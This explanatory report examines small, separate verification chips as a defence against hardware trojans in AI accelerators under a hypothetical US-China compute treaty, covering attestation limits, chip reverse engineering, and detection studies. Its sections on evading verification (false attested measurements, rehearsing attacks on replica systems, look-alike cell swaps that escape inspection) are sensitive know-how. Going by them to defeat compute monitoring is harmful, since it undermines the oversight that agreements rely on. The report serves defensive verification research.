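# Small, separate verification chips as a defence against hardware trojans

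## What is a small verification chip meant to do that the AI accelerator cannot?

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden alteration of a chip's design or fabrication that makes the chip misbehave. For example, it might leak a secret key or disable a check when a particular signal arrives. Trojans matter for AI governance because two rival states that agreed to limit AI development would each want evidence that the other was complying, and much of that evidence would pass through electronics that one of them had designed or built.

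AI accelerators are the large processors, usually GPUs, that train and run AI models. Each one holds tens of billions of transistors, so inspecting it completely is very difficult. Several research groups therefore propose a verification module, a small device separate from the accelerator that gathers or checks evidence of what the accelerator did. They hope the module can be simple enough for a distrustful government to examine all of it.

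### Why the accelerator's own report is not enough

Suppose two rival states sign an agreement that sets a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to police such agreements, describes this threshold as a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The prover operates the accelerators and claims to comply, and the verifier checks that claim. In a two-way deal, each state is both. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya makes worst-case assumptions about both parties. The prover is assumed to be a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules unnoticed. The verifier is assumed to be a similar coalition that wants to use inspections to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data.

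Modern accelerators can already provide some evidence that they can be trusted, through a technique called remote attestation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for facilities that guard AI model weights, describes how it works. As the accelerator starts up, it measures the firmware it loads and signs those measurements with a key that its own hardware protects. A remote party, such as a company renting the computer, can then check the signature without trusting the server around the chip.

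A rival state has much less reason to trust an accelerator's signed reports about itself. A valid signature shows only that something holding the key signed the message. A false report can still carry a valid signature if the manufacturer kept a copy of the key or a trojan feeds false measurements to the signing circuit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point to the same weakness in chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracts the private key can fake the location. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any scheme that relies on features inside the accelerator.

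The main worry depends on who made the accelerator. An American verifier checking Chinese-made accelerators would suspect the maker. If the accelerators are American-made but sit in a Chinese data centre, the verifier has less to fear from the maker, but the prover has physical possession of the chips and could attack them in a laboratory. The prover may in turn suspect that the American chips report more than the agreement allows.

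According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will require cloud operators outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence tool, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of hardware during inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. That may be enough to check customers under American export controls, but it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting the results as neutral evidence.

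### How a chip is made, and where a trojan can enter

Chip making is a long series of translations from a written description to a physical object. Different people carry out each step, often in different companies and countries.

| Step | What comes out of it | How a trojan could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Register-transfer level (RTL): a description of the chip as registers and the logic between them | A designer, or the supplier of a ready-made block, adds a few lines |
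| Synthesis | Netlist: the list of gates and their connections | Compromised design software inserts or swaps gates |
| Physical design | Layout: the geometric drawing of every layer | Someone with access to the files edits the wiring or fills an empty area |
| Mask making | Masks: the plates that carry each layer's pattern | Someone alters a pattern after the designer has handed over the files |
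| Fabrication | Wafers of finished chips | The factory changes the process itself, leaving the drawing untouched |
| Packaging | The chip in its housing, with its outside connections | The packager substitutes a chip or adds another one beside it |

A trojan inserted late in the process doesn't appear in the earlier design files. Reading the RTL can't show what the factory did, so an inspector has to trace the finished chip back through the layout and netlist to the reviewed RTL. Fabrication is the difficult step to check. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers built trojans by altering only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical behaviour, without adding gates or changing the layout.

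Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, regards supply-chain compromise as a more serious threat from a state than the modification of individual chips in a laboratory. Opening up and editing a chip works, but doing it to thousands of them is economically implausible, whereas a backdoor inserted at the design house, the foundry or the packaging plant spreads across a whole production run.

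### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a particular security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that people depend on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust.

An electricity meter shows what belongs in a trusted computing base (TCB). The claim "this household used 300 kilowatt-hours last month" depends on the current sensor, the counter, the display, and the seal that discourages the householder from rewiring the meter, so all of these are in the TCB. The household's kettle is not, because the meter will still count any power that a badly made kettle wastes.

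If the evidence for compliance is the accelerator's own signed report, the trusted computing base (TCB) includes the whole accelerator, its firmware, its signing key, and the design tools and factories used to make it. A separate module is meant to move the accelerator outside the TCB, so that verifying compliance doesn't depend on trusting it.

The TCB, though, includes more than the small chip at the centre of the module. It also includes the module's cabling, whatever stops the prover from routing data around the module, and the supporting electronics. Cankaya notes that a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link, needs a sophisticated signal processor just to turn light in a fibre into bits. A module with an unexamined signal processor in front of its core has a large TCB, even if the core itself is tiny and carefully inspected.

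### The case for a small module

The argument for trusting a module rests on four premises.

1. Inspection becomes feasible when a chip is small and simple.
2. The chips that inspectors examine represent the chips in service.
3. A small module can do the job that the agreement requires.
4. The module's findings are worth having although the accelerator stays untrusted.

All four have to hold at once, which is difficult because meeting one can make another harder to meet. Shrinking the module makes it easier to inspect but leaves less room for the functions it needs. Ansari reports that one published design for a security block, which checks a digitally signed licence, uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion, about two million times as many. The block would sit on the accelerator itself, so it illustrates how small a security function can be but is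 not an example of a separate module. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once the designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

Inspecting a sample of chips only helps if the sample represents the chips that are deployed. The most thorough inspection strips a chip layer by layer and destroys it, so no deployed chip has ever gone through it. Confidence in the deployed chips therefore depends on how inspectors choose their samples and on who handles the remaining chips afterwards. If a state can slip a different chip into one particular data centre, inspecting more samples will not reveal the swap.

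How useful a verification chip's findings are depends on the question. Baker and colleagues divide verification into separate tasks: confirming that declared workloads ran as claimed, confirming that models, data and code have the required properties, accounting for all the use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. A module attached to a known accelerator can help with the declared workloads and the accounting. It does not help find undeclared data centres, and a state that could hide one might still run its monitored accelerators exactly as declared.

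### An adversary that has to stay hidden

The attacker in this literature is a state, with a state's designers, factories, laboratories and access to buildings. Scher and Thiergart frame their whole report around how the United States and China would each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement. A perfect guarantee against such an attacker looks unachievable.

The opponent has a handicap, however: it wants to remain in the agreement. A government that was willing to cheat openly could simply expel the inspectors. Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only when the odds of getting away with it are good enough. If *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating, cheating is unattractive when

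*p* × *C* > *G*.

A one-in-five chance of discovery is enough to deter a violation if the loss from discovery is more than five times the gain from the violation. The chance of discovery also grows the longer the cheating continues. If each day of cheating carries an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of still being undiscovered after 60 days is about 5% (0.95 to the power of 60). Random checks that miss most violations can therefore still deter a long one.

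A trojan in the module would achieve little by switching it off, because the verifier in Cankaya's design expects a steady stream of commitments and would treat silence as a warning sign. Commitments are cryptographic hashes that fix the data now so that someone can check it later. To deceive the verifier, the trojan has to keep producing false commitments that remain plausible under later checks. If the verifier is malicious, a module that has captured secrets for it still needs a covert channel, an unnoticed route for getting them out of the building.

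The weak point in this reasoning is its assumption that the attempts are independent. Cankaya concedes that an attacker can build a replica of the verification system and rehearse in private, and will then use only the attacks that worked reliably. An exploit that works on day one for a reason the verifier has not thought of will probably still work on day sixty. Layering different defences therefore helps more than repeating the same check.

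*C* is also smaller than it looks when the prover has an excuse. A hash mismatch might mean cheating, a cosmic ray or a software bug. If the prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, it loses little by being detected, but if the verifier treats every bug as a treaty violation, the agreement will collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to measure ordinary error rates beforehand and agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches. The draft does not specify how large a violation would have to be to matter. This is an important gap, since a state that expected a decisive advantage from one secret training run might accept a high risk of exposure.

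For the same reason, some authors ask for tamper evidence, meaning that nobody can alter the device without leaving traces, rather than tamper-proofing, meaning that nobody can alter it at all. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. For firms and non-state groups, protection has to make cheating more expensive than complying. States own laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it with an ion beam, so Ansari asks only that their attacks leave something for inspectors to find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards.

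This lower standard is still demanding. Cankaya doubts that seals and similar devices will give full assurance against a capable state in the near future, if ever, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will monitor the equipment for as long as it is in use.

### Who proposes separate modules, and where matters stood in late 2026

The proposals take several forms. Scher and Thiergart consider a secondary processor installed beside existing accelerators. They also discuss the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a design by Petrie and colleagues in which a secure processor shares a protective enclosure with the accelerator and supervises what goes in and out. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and favour those that use external devices, namely network taps and analog sensors such as power meters, partly because operators could fit some of these devices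 to existing accelerators. An Oxford-led group also proposes verification hardware in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that records a cluster's traffic.

Researchers disagree about whether rival states should rely on shared trusted hardware. Baker and colleagues describe devices that both sides would trust because both had vetted them. Cankaya thinks the field should largely give up on complex processors that two rival states both trust, and would have each side use its own hardware and compare results.

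None of this is ready to install. Ansari's paper is the most systematic assessment of how far along the hardware is. It covers 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification, seven for enforcement) and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Cloud billing records and power monitoring are available today, but a treaty would need on-chip metering of computation and FlexHEG-style verification more, and those still require research. Physical inspection is an exception, since it suits a treaty and is deployable now. The ratings are one author's reading of published work. The list has no separate entry for network taps, so it is a better guide to chips with built-in controls than to external modules.

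Estimates of the delay vary widely. Ansari expects six to eight years or more before the critical on-chip mechanisms are in wide use. Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it, though Ansari notes that nobody has yet fabricated it or tested it against physical attack. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months for deployment, using parts already on sale, is a design requirement rather than a result. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress.

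Interest has grown all the same. Amodo Design, an engineering firm that develops verification hardware, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, American, Chinese and other researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), judged in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to check, and that verification tools would let them reopen.

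Diplomacy between the US and China is even further behind. After a summit in late September, they planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to lead to incident notification rather than comprehensive governance. The channel was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), although the US Treasury Secretary said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems. Later that month, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that the two sides had reached an understanding on major military decisions but that neither had explained how to put it into practice. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public agreement or pilot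 project that uses separate verification modules.

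## How does the work of inspecting a chip grow with its size and process node?

The case for a small verification module starts from the premise that inspectors can examine a small, simple chip completely. The difficulty of inspection depends on the chip's area and its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. Engineers name nodes in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean finer features. Large accelerators are hard to inspect because they combine a large area with fine features. A well-funded state could probably manage the time needed to photograph an entire accelerator, but preparing the silicon without damaging it and getting a trustworthy drawing to compare it with are harder.

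### From a packaged chip to a netlist

Inspectors reverse engineer a chip by taking it apart layer by layer, photographing each layer and working out the circuit from the pictures. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 peer-reviewed publications on this process, and *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same workflow.

Of the steps in an inspection, opening the package depends least on the chip's size. Acid dissolves the usual plastic housing and exposes the die, the piece of silicon inside. Some packages have a metal lid over several dies, and inspectors mill the lid off. They often then destroy one die by cutting across it to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of. One cut per type of chip is usually enough.

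The inspectors then delayer the chip, removing one layer at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding it with ions. They have to repeat this work for every layer. It also gets harder with area because the surface has to stay flat, and a tilt that does no harm across 2 mm can cut through several layers by the far edge of a die nearly 3 cm wide. The operator has to stop before destroying the layer below, and finer nodes leave less room for error because their layers are thinner. Some inspectors work from the back of the die instead, but they still have to thin the silicon very evenly because electron microscopes are very sensitive to the thickness of the material at the surface, according to *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023).

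A scanning electron microscope then sweeps a beam across each exposed layer and records a brightness value at every point. The number of points grows in proportion to the area and number of layers, and with the inverse square of the pixel size, so halving the width of a pixel quadruples the work. The operator also has to tune the settings for each instrument and type of layer.

The microscope captures only a small tile of the chip at a time, and Hepp and colleagues mention up to 1,000 images for a single layer. Software stitches the tiles together by matching their overlapping edges, then stacks the finished layers so that the connections between them line up. The number of tiles grows with the chip's area and number of layers, and finer features require more accurate alignment.

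Recognising the circuit is easier than one would expect from the number of transistors, because designers build digital logic by reusing small, ready-made layouts many times. Each of these layouts, called standard cells, contains one gate or storage element. Once inspectors have a reliable picture of each type of cell, software can compare every copy with it. The human effort therefore depends heavily on the number of cell types, while the amount of computation grows with the total number of cells.

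The wires don't repeat in this way, so to produce a netlist, software has to trace each one across the metal layers and through the vias, the small vertical connections between layers. Earlier mistakes show up in the netlist as broken wires or false connections. Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic, so people will have to correct some of the output, and the number of corrections grows with the number of wires.

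If the inspectors have the chip's layout, they can compare the pictures with it and skip much of this reconstruction, though they would still need formal verification to show that the layout matches the reviewed RTL. Without the layout, they must work out what a long list of unnamed gates does. Hepp and colleagues describe this as exploratory work with no fixed order, in which analysts split the netlist into modules, look for clock and reset signals, and trace data paths. That work grows with the variety of the design as well as its size. An accelerator made of thousands of similar cores may be easier to understand than its transistor count suggests, but the inspectors still have to image every core, because a trojan could be in just one of them.

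Published figures for cost and time are rough. Karadağ and colleagues put the equipment for preparing and imaging samples in the multi-million-dollar range. Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *SAMSEM*, say preparation and imaging can take weeks to months. Neither gives a price for inspecting a whole chip.

### A test on four chips

The best public test of this kind of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. It tested how well inspectors could find small alterations in real chips as the process node shrank, using four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm.

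Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the layouts and the finished silicon. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a press release about the work, the researchers could not insert trojans into finished chips, so they altered the layouts instead. The comparison is the same either way, because the chip contains something that the layout does not show.

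A "red team" altered the drawing of each chip in ten random places, making 40 changes in total among 3.4 million cells. In four of the ten places, the altered drawing showed filler, the inactive cells that occupy spare space, where the chip had a working logic cell. In the other six, the drawing showed a different logic cell from the one on the chip. A "blue team" then had to find the changes.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the bottom layer, where the cells are. Their software lined up the stitched photographs with the drawing and cut out an image of each cell. It searched for added cells by looking for vias where the drawing showed filler. It searched for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the type specified in the drawing.

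| Node | Total cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False reports (added / replaced) | Microscope time | Software time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 / 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 / 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 / 11 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
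| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 17 / 343 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 alterations, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The 90 nm chip produced far more false reports than the 65 and 40 nm chips, so false reports don't rise steadily as the node shrinks. Some of the trouble came from debris or dust, which affected 161 cells across the four chips. On the 28 nm chip, one speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells.

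The researchers called their results grounds for "cautious optimism" and expected that a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips would help. They tested only one chip per node, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the node from the effects of poor images or an unlucky choice of cells. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images and concluded that some cells with different functions look almost identical, which better images alone would not fix.

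Their timings also show that the manual work grew little between the 90 nm and 28 nm chips, while the computing time grew much more. Checking the reference pictures by hand took two to three hours for the 90 nm chip and two to four hours for the 28 nm chip, although the 28 nm chip had three times as many cells. On a laptop, locating the vias took one hour at 90 nm and 20 hours at 28 nm, where the noisier images required a slower method.

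False reports are manageable because inspectors can be paid to check them. At 28 nm there was about one for every 4,000 cells. If the same rate held for an accelerator with a billion cells (an illustrative figure), inspectors would have to check roughly 245,000 reports. At a minute each, that would take about 4,100 hours, or a little over two years' work for one person. A module chip with 50,000 cells would produce about a dozen false reports. Misses are more serious because nobody re-examines a cell that the software has passed.

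The test also did not cover the wiring. The blue team examined the layer that holds the cells, so these images would not have shown an attack that only rerouted a wire in a higher layer.

### Scaling the microscope time up to an accelerator

A rough calculation shows how area and fineness affect the imaging time:

imaging points = area × number of layers ÷ (pixel size)²

The inputs in this table are illustrative.

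| | Large accelerator | Small module chip |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 814 mm² | 4 mm² |
| Layers | 15 | 8 |
| Pixel size | 10 nm | 40 nm |
| Imaging points | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Time at 10 million points a second | 141 days | 33 minutes |

The 814 mm² figure is the area of Nvidia's H100. The small die is about twice the size of the largest region that Puschner and colleagues imaged, so it is a realistic size for a useful chip. The layer counts and pixel sizes are assumed round numbers.

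Inspecting the accelerator takes about 6,100 times as many points as inspecting the small chip. Area accounts for a factor of about 204, the finer pixels for 16 and the extra layers for a little under two. Keeping the module small therefore helps more than using an old process node. Even with 15 layers and 10 nm pixels, the 4 mm² chip would take only 17 hours to inspect.

The scanning speed is the least certain assumption. Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues (2020), in *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation*, imaged a smart-card chip at 10 microseconds per point, or 100,000 points a second. Each image was 4,096 pixels and apparently 150 micrometres across, so a pixel was about 37 nm wide, close to the 40 nm assumed for the small chip. At that speed, scanning the small chip would take 56 hours and scanning the accelerator would take 39 years.

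Puschner and colleagues' microscope times, which presumably include moving and refocusing as well as scanning, provide another check. Imaging a single layer took them 12 to 50 hours per square millimetre, with the two finer chips taking two to four times as long as the two coarser ones. At those rates, eight layers of a 4 mm² die would take roughly two to ten weeks. Fifteen layers of the accelerator would take 52 years at the 28 nm chip's rate, and probably longer because the accelerator is made at a much finer node.

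Fifty-two years is the time for one microscope. Inspectors could delayer several copies of the same accelerator to different depths and work on them in parallel. With 150 microscopes, the job would take a little over four months. *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy chip supply chains by the blockchain research company Flashbots, puts the price of precise, advanced electron microscopes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. At half a million dollars each, 150 would cost $75 million, which is a lot for a university but not very much for a government worried about a rival's AI programme. The images would fill about 120 terabytes at one byte per point, which any data centre can store.

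Beam time alone does not make it impossible to image a large accelerator. But splitting the work across many copies means that no single chip is fully inspected, so the result depends on the copies being alike. A small chip avoids this compromise because one laboratory can image all the layers of one die in weeks.

### What better software and X-rays would change

Gehrmann and colleagues studied the wiring, which the four-chip test left out. Software trained to recognise the metal lines on one chip often failed on another, so analysts had to label new examples by hand for each chip and sometimes each layer. The team further trained Segment Anything Model 2, a general image-recognition model from Meta, on pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with features from about 200 nm down to 20 nm.

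One version of the model processes the whole image, but shrinking a large picture to fit the model makes neighbouring wires merge. The other processes small patches, where it shows fine wires clearly but sometimes adds false wires in areas that are nearly blank. A simple algorithm picks the better result for each patch and sends the patch to a person if both results look noisy.

The researchers counted only errors that would change the circuit: broken wires, false connections, and missing or invented lines. They measured these as a share of all the metal lines.

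| | Gehrmann and colleagues | Best earlier method they could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures of seven chips used in training | 0.72% | 4.44% |
| Pictures of seven chips the model had never seen | 5.53% | 22.25% |

Training on all 14 chips brought the error rate down to 0.62% on new pictures of those chips. The software would still make about 6,200 errors on a chip with a million metal lines, and might make 55,000 if the chip were unlike any in the training data. Inspectors who have the true layout can check each place where it disagrees with the software's output and decide whether the software or the chip is at fault, but without the layout they may not know where the errors are.

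The savings are mostly in labour. Further training took 69 hours on one H100, and analysts can then run the model on consumer hardware. Preparing and imaging the chip still takes weeks or months.

X-rays could change inspection more, because they pass through a chip and might reveal its layers without the need to strip them. Inspectors could then check a chip and still use it. But commercial X-ray scanners are far too coarse to show individual cells. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts their resolution at roughly 300 nm to 1 micrometre, and says that the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm in its own laboratories.

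A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, does much better. *BeST* (2026) used one in Hamburg to image part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller with three-dimensional pixels 8.8 nm wide. The chip had first been thinned from the back, so it was not quite the untouched chip that an inspector would want to return to service.

X-ray imaging is also slow. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022), a full scan of a 16 nm circuit took 12.5 hours for an area of about 25 by 93 micrometres. At that rate, a 4 mm² die would take nearly two and a half years and an 814 mm² accelerator about 500 years. The scan was the reference for a method meant to need far fewer measurements, so these times should fall. For now, X-rays look better suited to checking a suspicious spot than to examining a whole chip.

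### Why an accelerator is still so hard to inspect

Delayering can fail in ways that extra microscopes don't fix. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because preparation errors are irreversible and each step depends on the one before. For illustration, if an operator removed each layer cleanly 95% of the time, they would get through eight layers without a mistake 66% of the time, and through 15 layers 46% of the time. The risk of damage also grows with area. If dust or residue spoiled one spot in every 4 mm², the small chip would have one bad spot per layer, while the accelerator would have about 200. More copies can fill the gaps, as long as the bad spots fall in different places.

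The public evidence also doesn't cover current accelerators. Karadağ and colleagues found only four publications on chips with FinFETs, the upright transistors that manufacturers introduced at about 22 nm, and none on the newer gate-all-around transistors. They warn that inspectors cannot properly verify chips from current nodes. Some of the published results may also be weaker than they look, because Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of 30 sets of published tools and data.

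This record is weaker evidence of what states can do. Karadağ and colleagues note that practical reverse engineering is concentrated in national security and supply-chain work, where success would probably stay secret. A government may already be able to inspect an accelerator in full. But a treaty needs inspections that the other side trusts, and secret methods with unpublished error rates would be a poor basis for that trust.

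An accelerator package also contains more than one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, join two large dies with a total of 208 billion transistors. Stacks of memory dies sit beside the processor. Six stacks of nine dies, at an illustrative 100 mm² per die, would add 5,400 mm² of silicon, more than six times the area of the H100's processor. Memory is very repetitive, so it should be easier to check with software, but inspectors have to separate or grind through the bonded stacks to reach each die. They could ask for loose dies instead, but that would leave the packaging unchecked.

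Finally, the inspectors need the layout, which chip companies rarely release. Flashbots describes a complicated set of confidentiality agreements. Factories give designers a process design kit, which contains the standard cells and rules for a particular node, and usually forbid them to publish layouts made with it. Designers also license blocks such as memory controllers from other firms, which have their own secrets to protect. Puschner and colleagues had the layouts of all four chips because a team member had designed them, but an inspector examining a rival's accelerator would not have that advantage.

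A purpose-built verification chip could avoid much of this work, but with drawbacks. The most advanced open design kit that Flashbots identified was for 130 nm. A chip with a fully public layout at that node would also be easier for inspectors to photograph, because its features are large. However, Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can mean a 20-fold difference in cost and a five- to tenfold difference in power or speed. OpenTitan, a project that develops an openly documented security chip, publishes much of its design but keeps the layout closed so that it can use a more advanced node. Two states would only need to show the layout to each other's inspectors, but the factory would still have to agree to hand over what it regards as a trade secret.

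## How small an alteration can escape inspection?

An inspector with the chip's layout and good pictures of the silicon still has to account for every cell, while an attacker needs only one change that matters. The inspector has one advantage in return: if a trojan consists of several altered cells, finding any one of them exposes it. Suppose inspectors catch each altered cell with probability *d*, independently of the others. Their chance of finding a trojan made of *k* altered cells is

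1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ.

If *d* is 0.9, inspectors would find a one-cell trojan 90% of the time and a three-cell trojan 99.9% of the time. The dangerous trojans are therefore those that are very small or use alterations for which *d* is close to zero. Researchers have demonstrated trojans with both properties.

### How big a trojan has to be

A trojan usually has a trigger, which decides when it acts, and a payload, which does the damage. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes how a factory can put a trojan into a finished layout by adding, replacing or removing circuits. Researchers have demonstrated triggers ranging from many extra gates to none. The paper illustrates its method with a trojan of six added components.

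An attack that replaces cells can need even fewer of them. Dorschel and colleagues swapped three cells in a 65 nm layout of Ibex, a small processor core, or two in a 28 nm layout, to make the check on privileged operations always pass. They never sent these layouts to a factory.

The table compares these sizes with two illustrative hosts, a module chip with 50,000 cells and an accelerator with a billion.

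| Alteration | Cells added or replaced | Share of the module chip | Share of the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippel and colleagues' illustration | 6 | 0.012% | 0.0000006% |
| Swap in Ibex at 65 nm | 3 | 0.006% | 0.0000003% |
| Swap in Ibex at 28 nm | 2 | 0.004% | 0.0000002% |
| Change of doping only | 0 | none | none |

A small chip leaves less room to hide extra circuits. An attacker who wants to add them cannot enlarge the die, because the designer would notice, and moving the existing circuits aside risks breaking the chip's timing. Trippel and colleagues therefore expect the attacker to look for empty space. If a tenth of the positions on each chip were empty (an illustrative figure), the accelerator would have 100 million empty positions and the module chip would have 5,000, which is still far more than the six a small trojan needs.

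The smallest change is also no easier to see on a small chip. A replaced cell looks the same under the microscope whether it has 50,000 neighbours or a billion, so *d* doesn't improve. Inspectors can spend much more time on each cell, but this helps only if the images show a difference. At ten seconds per cell, one person could look at every cell of the module chip in about 140 hours, while the accelerator would take roughly 1,400 working years.

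### Cells that look alike from the back

To find out whether poor pictures or similar cells caused the misses in the four-chip test, Dorschel and colleagues designed a measure of similarity that depends as little as possible on the noise in any one picture.

In a picture taken from the back of the chip, each cell appears as a pattern of bright dots and grey regions on a dark background. The dots are vias, and the researchers used only their positions. For each type of cell, they built a reference pattern in four steps:

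1. They chose 50 copies at random and shifted them until as many vias as possible lined up. Two vias matched if they were closer together than half the chip's minimum feature spacing.
2. They kept a via only if it appeared in most of the copies, which removed nearly all the specks and artefacts.
3. They took the centre of each cluster of matching vias as its true position.
4. They checked the result by eye against real cells and recalculated the patterns that didn't fit, which were fewer than one in ten.

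They then lined up the reference patterns of two types and calculated

similarity = matched vias ÷ all the vias in both cells.

A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical. For example, two versions of an OR gate together had 16 vias, of which 12 matched, so they scored 0.75. The researchers compared only cell types with different functions and equal width, because a cell of another width would not fit in the same place.

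| Node | Average similarity | Pairs scoring 1 | Score of the tenth most similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 0.99 |

Most pairs of cells are easy to tell apart. The exceptions are mainly pairs of opposites, which the researchers call "invisible inversions". Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nm consist of an inverter, which reverses its input, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The fifth, like the identical pair at 90 nm, consists of an XOR gate, which outputs a 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs a 1 when they agree. In the identical pair at 40 nm, one cell supplies a constant 1 and the other a constant 0. Swapping one member of a pair for the other reverses a signal without changing the wiring.

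Dorschel and colleagues conclude that cells become harder to tell apart as features shrink, and they predict that the trend will continue below 28 nm. They suspect that tighter packing forces the vias into more regular patterns. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the trend comes mostly from the jump from 40 to 28 nm. Among the three older nodes, pairs of highly similar cells are most common at 65 nm and least common at 40 nm. The study also covers only one library per node, so it can't separate the effect of the node from the habits of whoever drew the cells.

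A chip with few risky cell types can still contain many risky cells. By the researchers' counts, the 28 nm chip contains about 9,600 cells that have an identical-looking opposite, or 0.7% of its total. The 90 nm chip has only one such pair of types but uses them about 8,300 times, which is 1.8% of its cells. The 40 nm chip has just 31 such cells. A module that mainly computes hashes would probably resemble the 90 nm chip in this respect, because common hash functions use XOR heavily.

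### What the new detector catches

Dorschel and colleagues also turned their measure into a detector. It flags a cell when some other type fits clearly better than the one named in the layout, whereas the earlier software flagged any cell that didn't look enough like the named type. A speck of dust makes a cell fit every type a little worse, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm than before.

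They ran the detector on the replaced cells from the four-chip test.

| Node | Replaced cells found, new detector | Found, earlier method | False reports, new detector | False reports, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 91 | 343 |

The detector found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier method had missed. Dorschel and colleagues' counts show fewer false reports at only two of the four nodes, although they claim an improvement at three. The 65 nm images contain bright artefacts that the software misidentifies as vias. The earlier method works better on those images because it compares the whole image of a cell, and the researchers suggest using both methods.

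Even the highest of these false-report rates would be tolerable on a small chip. At the 65 nm rate, a chip with 50,000 cells would produce about 440 false reports, which one person could check in a day at a minute each. An accelerator with a billion cells would produce nearly nine million false reports.

Finding all 24 cells is only partly reassuring, because the red team had chosen them at random and an informed attacker would choose look-alikes. To test that case, the researchers took the ten most similar pairs of cells at each node and compared every copy of each cell with its partner's reference pattern, as if someone had swapped them.

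At 90 nm, the detector could not separate the most similar pair but made almost no mistakes on the other nine. At 65 nm, it missed about a fifth of the swaps or fewer for eight pairs, and about half for the other two. Every method failed on the 40 nm pair that supplies constant signals. At 28 nm, the detector missed most swaps among the five identical pairs and did much better from the sixth pair onwards.

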